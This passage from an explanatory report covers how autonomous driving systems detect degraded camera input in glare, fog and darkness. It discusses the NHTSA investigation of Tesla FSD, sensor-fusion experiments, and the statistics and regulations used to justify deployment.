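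Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several bad images in a row, but this delays detection. At 30 images per second, waiting for 15 of them takes half a second, and a car at 30 m/s travels 15 meters in that time.

### How much warning a driver needs at 30 m/s

The table follows a car traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) from the moment its camera becomes unreliable. The first three times are illustrative assumptions, and the last row assumes firm braking at 7 m/s².

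| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Software recognizes the degraded input | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| Software decides and alerts the driver | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Driver understands the alert and starts to brake | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| Car brakes to a stop | 4.3 s | 64 m |
| Total | 7.3 s | 154 m |

The car travels 90 meters before it starts to brake. If the driver is looking at a phone and takes 3 seconds to respond instead of 1.5, the total rises to 199 meters.

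For a stopped car ahead, the alert must come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would otherwise hit it, because the driver's response and the braking together take 109 meters. If the alert comes only 2 seconds before, the driver starts to brake 15 meters from the stopped car and hits it at about 26 m/s, or 95 km/h. The crash record would show that the driver was warned, even though the alert did almost nothing to reduce the impact.

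A car that brakes on its own doesn't have to wait for the driver. With the same one-second detection time, it could stop within 94 meters, but firm braking without an obvious reason could cause a rear-end collision. A gentler stop at 2 m/s² takes 15 seconds and 225 meters, and the car must stay in its lane throughout. The policy therefore needs some robustness even if detection is perfect, because it may have to steer on poor images until the car has stopped.

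Slowing down early is often the better response. At 20 m/s, with the same delays as in the table, the total distance falls from 154 to 89 meters. A false alarm is also less disruptive when it causes a modest reduction in speed rather than an emergency stop, so engineers can set the alarm threshold lower.

### The US investigation of Tesla

Whether drivers get enough warning is central to a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver assistance system that requires constant driver supervision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the investigation on October 17, 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. In one crash, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another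 involved a reported injury. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles when it opened.

On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. The case now covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The 2024 document described the alleged defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. The 2026 documents describe it more specifically, as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

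NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla introduced a degradation detection system when it began to move away from radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update to the system on June 28, 2024, one day after submitting its report on a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. That is weaker than saying it would have prevented them, and the update apparently would not have changed the other six. In its opening summary for EA26002,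 NHTSA said its concern extended to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". At that time, the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also planned to analyze six more recent incidents.

These crashes can't be used to calculate how often the detection system fails, because investigators selected cases where something had gone wrong, which leaves out any crashes that a timely warning prevented. Tesla also said that limitations in its data and labeling kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher. The investigation covers every version of FSD, so its evidence is more about camera sensing and driver warnings than about end-to-end driving.

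On July 2, 2026, the agency sent Tesla a list of 24 requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Among other things, it demands:

- the greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed;
- the time from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognizes it, and from first detection until the driver gets an alert;
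- the time from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged, the time from an alert until it disengages, and any braking or steering it performs by then;
- the conditions it cannot recognize at all;
- counts of correct, missed and false detections for two versions of the detection software, with their thresholds;
- changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and unneeded braking in poor visibility, and any resulting increase in missed detections;
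- for each crash, the visibility alerts, the time between the last one and the crash, and the speed at impact;
- research on how quickly drivers respond when they need to intervene;
- monthly mileage with FSD and in other driving modes since July 2024.

With the detection distances and times, investigators could redo the stopping-distance calculation above with real values. For example, if FSD could detect a stopped car in glare only from 80 meters away, firm braking from 30 m/s would take 64 of those meters and leave about half a second for everything that must happen before braking. The mileage would help them estimate how often crashes occur.

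The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear. It notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure compensation with light shining into the camera. Tesla's answers may therefore contain little information about how FSD drives on a normal night.

Several requests concern the driver's share of the time budget. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency wants to know why. A driver who is watching the road could easily miss a silent message on a screen, and at 30 m/s the car travels 30 meters during each second of delay. The agency also asks whether 15 public statements and videos by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, are accurate. In one, Musk replied "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In separate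 correspondence, NHTSA objected that promoting FSD to drowsy drivers implies that it can operate safely without continuous monitoring. If drivers believe this, the 1.5-second response time in the table is too optimistic.

Most of Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the request about false detections to September 23 because Tesla said it needed more time to compile the studies behind its changes. The investigation was still under way on December 5, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an article by the Chinese car channel 试驾备忘录 (2026) that is labeled as AI-generated.

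An investigation does not mean the agency has found a defect. Electrek (2026) explains that an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, and Bloomberg News described the upgrade as a possible basis for seeking a recall.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

The case has renewed a dispute over whether a car should rely on cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. 试驾备忘录 reports two of its reasons. Musk argues that conflicting sensors create ambiguity, which is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. Tesla also fitted its own high-precision radar to some Model S and Model X cars but dropped it on the grounds that radar lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio.

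The conflict Musk describes is real. Suppose that in glare a camera misses a stopped car 10 percent of the time and radar misses it 5 percent of the time, independently of each other. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, it misses only 0.5 percent of stopped cars but also brakes for either sensor's false detections. If it brakes only when both do, it avoids braking for most false detections but misses 14.5 percent of stopped cars, more than with the camera alone. Removing the radar avoids this choice, but the car loses a way to detect that its camera has failed.

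Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had eliminated the degradation glare causes in the camera itself, using "direct photon-counting". The name suggests that the network reads raw sensor values instead of a processed image. That could preserve contrast that processing would remove, but it can't recover detail lost to saturated pixels or fog. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and test results, which should show how much the method helps.

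Adding other sensors can help because they fail under different conditions than cameras do. Radar's radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does, and a low sun doesn't affect them. Lidar works at night, but fog and dust scatter its beams. Neither can read the color of a traffic light, so both supplement cameras rather than replace them. Price is becoming less of an obstacle, at least in China, where 试驾备忘录 reports that the cost of a lidar has fallen to something on the order of a thousand yuan.

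Some second-hand evidence suggests that people at Tesla shared these concerns. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件*, from the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), cites earlier reports that Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. It adds that Musk later admitted privately that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but insisted that no satisfactory radar was available.

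In its letter, NHTSA also demands everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only sensing. The title is suggestive but does not establish what the document concluded or what Tesla knew when it removed the radar.

VG-SAF tests experimentally whether a second sensor helps when the first one degrades. Its camera and lidar networks each estimate how reliable every part of their input is. During training, software adds artificial damage such as mud, flare or darkness and records its location and strength, so the networks can learn to recognize it. VG-SAF weakens the features from damaged areas and shifts weight toward the sensor that seems more reliable, so it can still use the rest of the camera image when mud covers part of it.

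It was tested in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometers. The table shows the average Driving Score over three runs. TransFuser is an existing policy that learns to combine camera and lidar but doesn't estimate their reliability.

| Policy | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 | | |
| Lidar only | | 16.8 | |
| Both, with equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
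| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

The results partly support both sides of the dispute. When the camera was damaged, adding a working lidar at equal weight did not improve the score, which fell by less than the normal variation between runs. This fits Tesla's concern that a second sensor doesn't help if the software combines the two badly. But TransFuser scored far higher than the camera-only policy under the same kind of camera damage, so a second sensor can help a great deal when the policy learns how to use it.

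The advantage of VG-SAF over TransFuser is less certain. Scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 points, so with three runs each, VG-SAF's leads of 8.5 to 13.7 points are only about two standard errors. VG-SAF led in all three conditions, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation. The test faults also came from the same catalog as the training faults, so the results may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

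The scores are also low in absolute terms. With a damaged camera, VG-SAF completed 91 percent of the route distance but lost about half its score to infractions. The comparison doesn't include a run with both sensors working, so we can't tell how much of the poor driving the damage caused. It also leaves out a lidar-only policy with a working lidar, which would show whether the car would drive just as well if it ignored a damaged camera.

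VG-SAF's weights only compare the sensors with each other, so they are not enough to decide when the car should stop. With 90 percent damage to the camera image, the average weight on camera features fell from 0.50 to 0.38 and the weight on the undamaged lidar rose from 0.25 to 0.34, which still left the damaged camera with the larger weight. When both sensors were damaged, the camera's weight increased, because the lidar seemed even less reliable. The car therefore also needs an absolute warning signal, such as V, that can rise when both sensors are unreliable.

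Compared with clean images, VG-SAF's own measure of unreliability was 37.5 times as high in a complete signal loss and 7.1 times as high in severe low light, but only 1.1 times as high when the colors shifted. The paper suggests that its image network is insensitive to color shifts. The training labels are probably part of the reason. The network is trained to multiply the measure by e^(3M), where M is the share of damage that the software records. Severe low light counted as 60 percent damage, so its target was about 6, while the color shift counted as 11 percent, so its target was only 1.4. The network learned to treat color shifts as minor, but the researchers had not tested how much they affect driving.

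When the signal is lost completely, VG-SAF can no longer identify which parts of the image are usable. The paper recommends adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback policy for such cases. A basic quality check could easily detect a completely black or white image, and the car could then slow down or stop without relying on the policy's estimate of its uncertainty.

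## What test results can justify before deployment

A developer who wants to release a driving policy has to get from "the policy passed these tests" to "it may drive in these conditions". That step rests on at least five premises:

1. The tests cover the conditions in which the car will drive.
2. The test images resemble what its cameras will record there.
3. The scores track harm, so a policy with a better score has fewer or milder crashes.
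4. The tester made enough runs to reveal the failures that matter.
5. The version on the road is the version that passed.

A developer can report every result accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion if one of these is false.

### Objections to each premise

Nobody can list every driving condition in advance. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, propose a method for arguing that an AI-based system is safe, and apply it to a driverless regional train. They note that measuring overall robustness is generally impractical, but measuring resistance to specific, well-defined conditions is feasible. For example, a test can check whether a policy stops for a stationary car from 50 km/h with the sun five degrees above the road ahead, but "robust to glare" is too vague to test.

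The developer also needs evidence that the list of tested conditions is nearly complete, and recordings of ordinary driving can provide some. Suppose engineers label each of 1,000 recorded hours with its most difficult condition, and 20 conditions appear only once. The chance that the next hour brings an unlisted condition is then about 20/1,000, or 2 percent, according to the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method.

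Synthetic test images are the least certain to resemble real ones. The Volkswagen that passed with artificial raindrops at the highest severity failed every run with real raindrops. An engineer's impression that synthetic and real images look alike is therefore weak evidence that the policy will respond to them in the same way. A better test is to run the policy on real and synthetic versions of a condition, matched on a measurable property such as lane-line contrast, and check that it fails in the same places.

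Scores may not reflect harm. An average over many good scenes can obscure a crash, and offline results predicted the Volkswagen's road failures only moderately well. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, fixed thresholds for one component's scores can also create false confidence when their effect on the whole system is unclear. The developer can address these problems by reporting collisions and impact speeds separately and by including cases with good offline scores in the road test. Impact speed matters because crash energy grows with its square, so a car that hits something at 40 km/h has four times the energy it would have at 20 km/h.

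A few runs reveal only common failures. It is best to decide in advance which failure rate the test must rule out, then calculate how many runs that requires.

Cars can change after they are tested. Further training on only clean images made one planner less robust to blur, and a new windshield or camera setting changes the input even if the policy stays the same. Developers should therefore tie each result to a particular version of the policy, camera software and hardware, and repeat a fixed set of tests after every change. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, partly addresses this. It requires the maker to identify the approved software, notify the authority of changes to the sensors or their installation, and document the data processing of any algorithm that keeps learning.

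### Turning results into operating limits

The operational design domain is the set of road, weather, light and speed conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate. For each condition, the tester finds the most severe level at which the policy still does what the developer claims, and the developer sets the domain's limit at a less severe level to leave a margin.

The size of that margin depends partly on how accurately the car can measure the condition. Suppose a policy stops safely from 50 km/h in fog with a visibility of 80 meters but not 70, and the car's visibility estimate has a standard error of 10 meters. If the car may drive only when it estimates at least 80 meters, then at that limit the real visibility will be below 80 meters about half the time. If the limit is 100 meters, the real visibility at the limit will be below 80 meters only about 2 percent of the time,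 assuming the errors are normally distributed.

The limits also depend on each other. A policy that fails in fog at 50 km/h may be safe in the same fog at 30 km/h, so the operating domain should list permitted combinations of visibility and speed.

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer sets the boundaries of the domain, but the system must recognize them. The conditions it must recognize include rain, snow, fog, time of day and light intensity. It must also anticipate leaving the domain and, at the boundary, bring the car to a safe stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². Stopping from 50 km/h at that rate takes 3.5 seconds and 24 meters, during which the policy must still steer in conditions slightly worse than the domain allows.

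A safety argument that excludes conditions such as blinding glare assumes that the car can recognize them. If the car doesn't notice the glare, the exclusion protects nobody. Whether the car notices is the central issue in the US investigation of Tesla. Very narrow limits are also dangerous, because they can make the car stop repeatedly in traffic. EU approval tests must therefore confirm that the system doesn't disrupt traffic, for example by blocking a lane with too many of these stops.

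### How much a rare condition adds to the total risk

Tests give a failure rate for each condition, but the total risk also depends on how often the car meets that condition:

R = Σ w_c · f_c,

where w_c is the share of driving time spent in condition c and f_c is the number of failures per hour in it.

Suppose one condition fills 1 percent of driving time and has 100 times the normal failure rate, f. The total is

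0.99f + 0.01 · 100f = 1.99f,

so the rare condition causes half of all failures. Ordinary road testing could easily miss it. If the normal rate is one failure in 10,000 hours, a 100-hour test contains only about one hour of the bad condition and has a 98 percent chance of showing no failure at all. Testers should therefore seek out difficult conditions deliberately, then use the formula to give them their proper weight.

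A developer can also use the formula to choose between remedies. Halving the failure rate in either the bad condition or all other driving lowers the total from 1.99f to 1.49f. Excluding the bad condition from the operational design domain nearly halves the total but gives up 1 percent of driving time. If the car recognizes the condition only 80 percent of the time, excluding it lowers the total only to about 1.2f.

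A low sun could plausibly be such a condition. At 50 degrees north around the equinox, the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon for about an hour after sunrise and an hour before sunset, or 17 percent of daylight hours. If cars travel equally in all directions, they head within 20 degrees of the sun 11 percent of the time. If the sky is clear half the time, cars face a low sun for about 1 percent of daytime driving.

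That average does not apply to everyone. Someone who commutes east at sunrise and west at sunset could face a low sun on half of their trips at that time of year. With the failure rates above, this person's risk would be about 25 times the fleet average. The EU regulation partly guards against overlooking such a group by requiring evidence that the system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario.

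### What failure-free runs can show

If a policy succeeds in each independent run with probability q, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is qⁿ. The 95 percent lower bound on q is the value at which that chance is 5 percent:

q = 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a failure | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

The retrained Volkswagen network completed all 12 runs in difficult conditions, with three runs each for wet road, mud, glare and raindrops. This supports a success rate of at least 78 percent for an equal mixture of the four conditions, but not for each condition separately. The bound also assumes that the runs were independent. Three runs on the same street in the same hour may share the same parked cars and nearly the same sun, so they may provide little more evidence than one run.

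Showing that fatal crashes are rare enough takes far more driving. The EU regulation gives an indicative target in a footnote of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour, or one in ten million hours, although manufacturers may use another measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system meets this target, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death. That would take 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, about five and a half years.

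Even 30 million hours of driving would show little about safety under a low sun. If the sun is low for 1 percent of driving time, only 300,000 of those hours include it, and the upper bound for them is 10⁻⁵ fatalities per hour, 100 times the target. If the software is updated during those years, the hours driven before the update may also no longer count as evidence.

Mileage alone can't justify a first release. Developers need to estimate crash risk from quantities they can measure sooner, such as how often the car meets a dangerous situation, how often the policy then fails and how often a backup prevents the crash. Multiplying the failure rates of the policy and the backup assumes that they fail independently. If glare blinds both the policy's camera and the camera used for emergency braking, the estimated risk will be far too low.

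### What standards and laws require

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken. Engineers have to identify "triggering conditions", the specific driving conditions that initiate a system reaction contributing to hazardous behavior, such as sun glare that hides a stopped car from a working camera. They also have to evaluate the system's response and search for conditions they don't yet know about. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles, including their safety requirements, training and test data, and the argument that they are safe enough. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a documented set of claims with arguments and evidence for each. It also calls for indicators that test those claims after release. All three standards leave the developer to set and defend the acceptable failure rate, so none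 contains a pass mark for glare or darkness.

The EU regulation sets pass marks and also requires an argument. It lists "low sunlight glaring cameras" as an example of a critical scenario, but none of its numerical marks is specific to glare.

| Subject | Requirement | Pass mark or argument |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cuts in at a speed difference of 60 km/h | Avoid the collision if it is more than 1.64 seconds away, whatever the environmental conditions | Pass mark |
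| Pedestrian crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h | Avoid the collision at speeds up to 60 km/h | Pass mark |
| Hidden pedestrian or cyclist crosses | Reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h | Pass mark |
| Light, fog, rain and snow | Recognize when they exceed the operating limits | Required, but with no stated accuracy |
| Poor conditions or faulty sensor data | Demonstrate "adequate robustness" of perception | Argument |
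| Conditions in the domain that nobody tested | Satisfy the authority that the car drives safely | Argument |

The cut-in requirement comes closest to a pass mark for degraded images. Its limit is

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the difference in speed, β is braking of 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds to start braking and τ is 0.3 seconds to reach full force. It applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If glare delays braking by a further half second at a speed difference of 60 km/h, the car hits the other vehicle at 36 km/h instead of stopping in time. A maker may depart from these parameters if it documents its own and shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk, so even the pass marks are partly open to argument.

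The approval authority must perform or witness physical tests, and a maker can't replace them with simulation. The tests must cover different environmental conditions within the vehicle's operational design domain, but the regulation does not specify the sun's height or the number of runs. Guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers approval tests and the operational design domain. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) added detailed requirements for automated parking, the first use that the Commission prepared to exempt from a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. Under these requirements, the car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with obstacles in its path. The approval authority sets the exact pass criteria.

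A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries where makers certify their own vehicles. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under the United Nations notice (2026), it will count as adopted six months after July 30, 2026, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

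*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) explains that both texts require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and that the maker must support this with a safety case. A co-chair of the drafting group said at a meeting that the rules rely more on this case, the maker's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A June 2026 proposal would also require makers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

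The human benchmark is hard to apply when the sun is low, because even a careful driver who slows down and lowers the visor may crash more often than in good light. A maker could compare its system with careful drivers in glare or with careful drivers in general, and the second target could be much stricter. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes draft guidance under which makers explain how they determine the benchmark and no single approach is presumed better.

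China has a mandatory standard for systems that drive without constant supervision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

In the US, makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly through enforcement and defect investigations after the vehicles are on the road. The consumer organization Consumer Reports (2026) described this system in comments to the agency on the UN draft and called for independent assessment of safety cases. It also argued that comparing automated vehicles with a hypothetical careful driver is insufficient without objective criteria, and that nobody can interpret crash counts without the miles driven. In its 2024 survey, 79 percent of US adults supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect and respond to road users as well as a human would.

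The global technical regulation does not automatically change US law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each participating country is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of it, but may decline in writing. In October 2026, NHTSA sent the UN working group an outline whose potential chapters included safety cases and validation (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

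Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, added "robustness layers" to its crash-avoidance tests in 2026. In the standard tests, the manufacturer predicts how the car will perform at each combination of speed and impact location, and Euro NCAP checks a random selection on a track. The perception layers vary conditions such as rain, fog, dirt, ice, sun glare, headlight glare, darkness (1 lux), and clutter such as traffic signs or stationary pedestrians. Other layers vary the target's speed, position and heading, or how the driver acts before the collision.

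In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how the layers that a tester can reproduce on a track affect sensors. They fitted a sedan with a production-grade camera and a long-range radar, and compared each sensor's detections with positions known to within 2 centimeters. At night, the camera detected the target much less often and misjudged its distance and speed more. Night conditions did not significantly affect the radar. Clutter did not significantly affect the camera and had only a small effect on the radar's distance error. Changing the target's heading reduced the camera's detection rate at 100 to 150 meters.

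Perez and colleagues conclude that carmakers can mostly meet the new requirements by tuning their control software, without more accurate sensors. That seems optimistic for a car that relies on cameras, given how badly darkness affected their camera. They did not test glare, rain, fog or dirt, which they expect to have a significant effect. The study covers only one camera with its own detection software and one radar, so darkness could affect an end-to-end policy more or less than it affected this camera.

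Euro NCAP treats the two groups of layers differently. When the target or the driver's actions vary, it requires performance to be no worse than the standard result and generally requires a track test to verify this. For most perception layers, including sun glare, manufacturers often rely on public-road data as evidence that the system works. Such data are persuasive only if they include how many hours had real glare and how often there was something to detect.

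### A test plan for a low sun

The example here is a policy that drives with cameras at up to 50 km/h, in a car that has a safety driver during testing. The numbers below are illustrative unless credited to a source.

The developer begins with a precise claim that the car stops for a stationary vehicle in its lane when the sky is clear and the sun is 2 to 10 degrees above the horizon and within 20 degrees of the car's heading. *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a stationary vehicle is a sensible choice. Simulated strong sunlight reduced a camera detector's score for stationary obstacles from 0.770 to 0.162, the largest loss in six scenarios. For a pedestrian crossing, the score fell from 0.883 to 0.429. The test measured detection rather than driving, but it identifies a weakness to look for.

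The tester adds glare at five strengths to 500 recorded scenes with a stationary vehicle ahead, placing it either over the vehicle or away from it. For each strength and position, the tester counts the collisions the glare causes and those it prevents, and records any increase in planned speed. The tester must set the limit for a pass beforehand. For example, glare of one strength might cause 15 collisions and prevent 5. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about one time in 24, so the developer should look for the cause before going further.

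On a closed track, a tester can film the same scene with and without glare, which is rarely possible on public roads. The tester parks a soft dummy car on the track and films it from the test car when the sun is low and again when the sun is higher. The tester then uses the contrast of the lane lines and the area of saturated pixels to choose a realistic strength of artificial glare. If the policy fails on the real images but passes on the matched synthetic ones, the tester corrects the synthetic glare and repeats the first stage.

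The simulator should include the camera's automatic exposure and the measured delay between image and command. One useful route passes a row of buildings with gaps every 20 meters. At 50 km/h, the sun appears about every 1.4 seconds. This tests whether the policy recovers between flashes or its errors build up.

To test the policy in real sun on the track, the team needs 59 runs toward the dummy without a failure, enough to support a success rate of at least 95 percent. The sun stays low for about an hour at each end of the day. If a run and the return trip take eight minutes, the team can make seven runs per session and needs nine clear sessions. A second dummy can serve as a comparison on the return trip, when the sun is behind the car. Spreading the runs over several days also makes them more independent. The team must decide in advance how to handle a failure, because adding runs until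 the result looks acceptable would invalidate the calculation. It could, for example, plan for 93 runs from the start and allow one failure, which supports the same 95 percent.

A team can use test results to limit how the car is used. Suppose the track tests show that the policy reliably detects the dummy from only 30 meters in glare, and the car then takes one second to start braking at 4 m/s². The stopping distance is 38 meters from 50 km/h and 27 meters from 40 km/h, so the limit in a low sun should be 40 km/h. The team repeats the 59 runs at that speed. Unlike fog, a low sun is predictable. The car can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, and slow down before it turns into the glare. It still needs to check for saturated pixels, because the calculation doesn't account for clouds or for reflections from glass and wet roads.

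Fifty-nine clean runs would still not justify driverless use, because the failure rate could be as high as 5 percent. If the car meets a stationary vehicle once in every ten hours of low-sun driving, that rate would mean one failure every 200 hours. The test result could justify a supervised trial at 40 km/h. To remove the safety driver, the developer would need many more runs, a backup system whose failures are shown to be independent of glare, or an operating domain that excludes low sun.

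**Monitoring.** During the trial, each car logs the hours it drives toward a low sun, its software version, and every serious intervention by the safety driver. If 200 cars drive five hours a day and 1 percent of that is toward a low sun, the fleet collects 600 relevant hours in 60 days. If there are no serious interventions in those hours, the 95 percent upper bound on their rate is five per 1,000 hours. If there are three or more, the developer should withdraw permission to drive toward a low sun until it understands the cause. If the true rate were one per 1,000 hours, three or more would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

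Exposure to low sun also depends on the season. At 50 degrees north in late December, the sun never climbs above about 17 degrees, so cars can face a low sun for much of the day. A trial run only in summer would underestimate this exposure, and the developer should recalculate it before relying on the same limits in winter. After each software update, the tester repeats the recorded scenes and a sample of track runs. The safety driver stays until the new version has met the same criteria.
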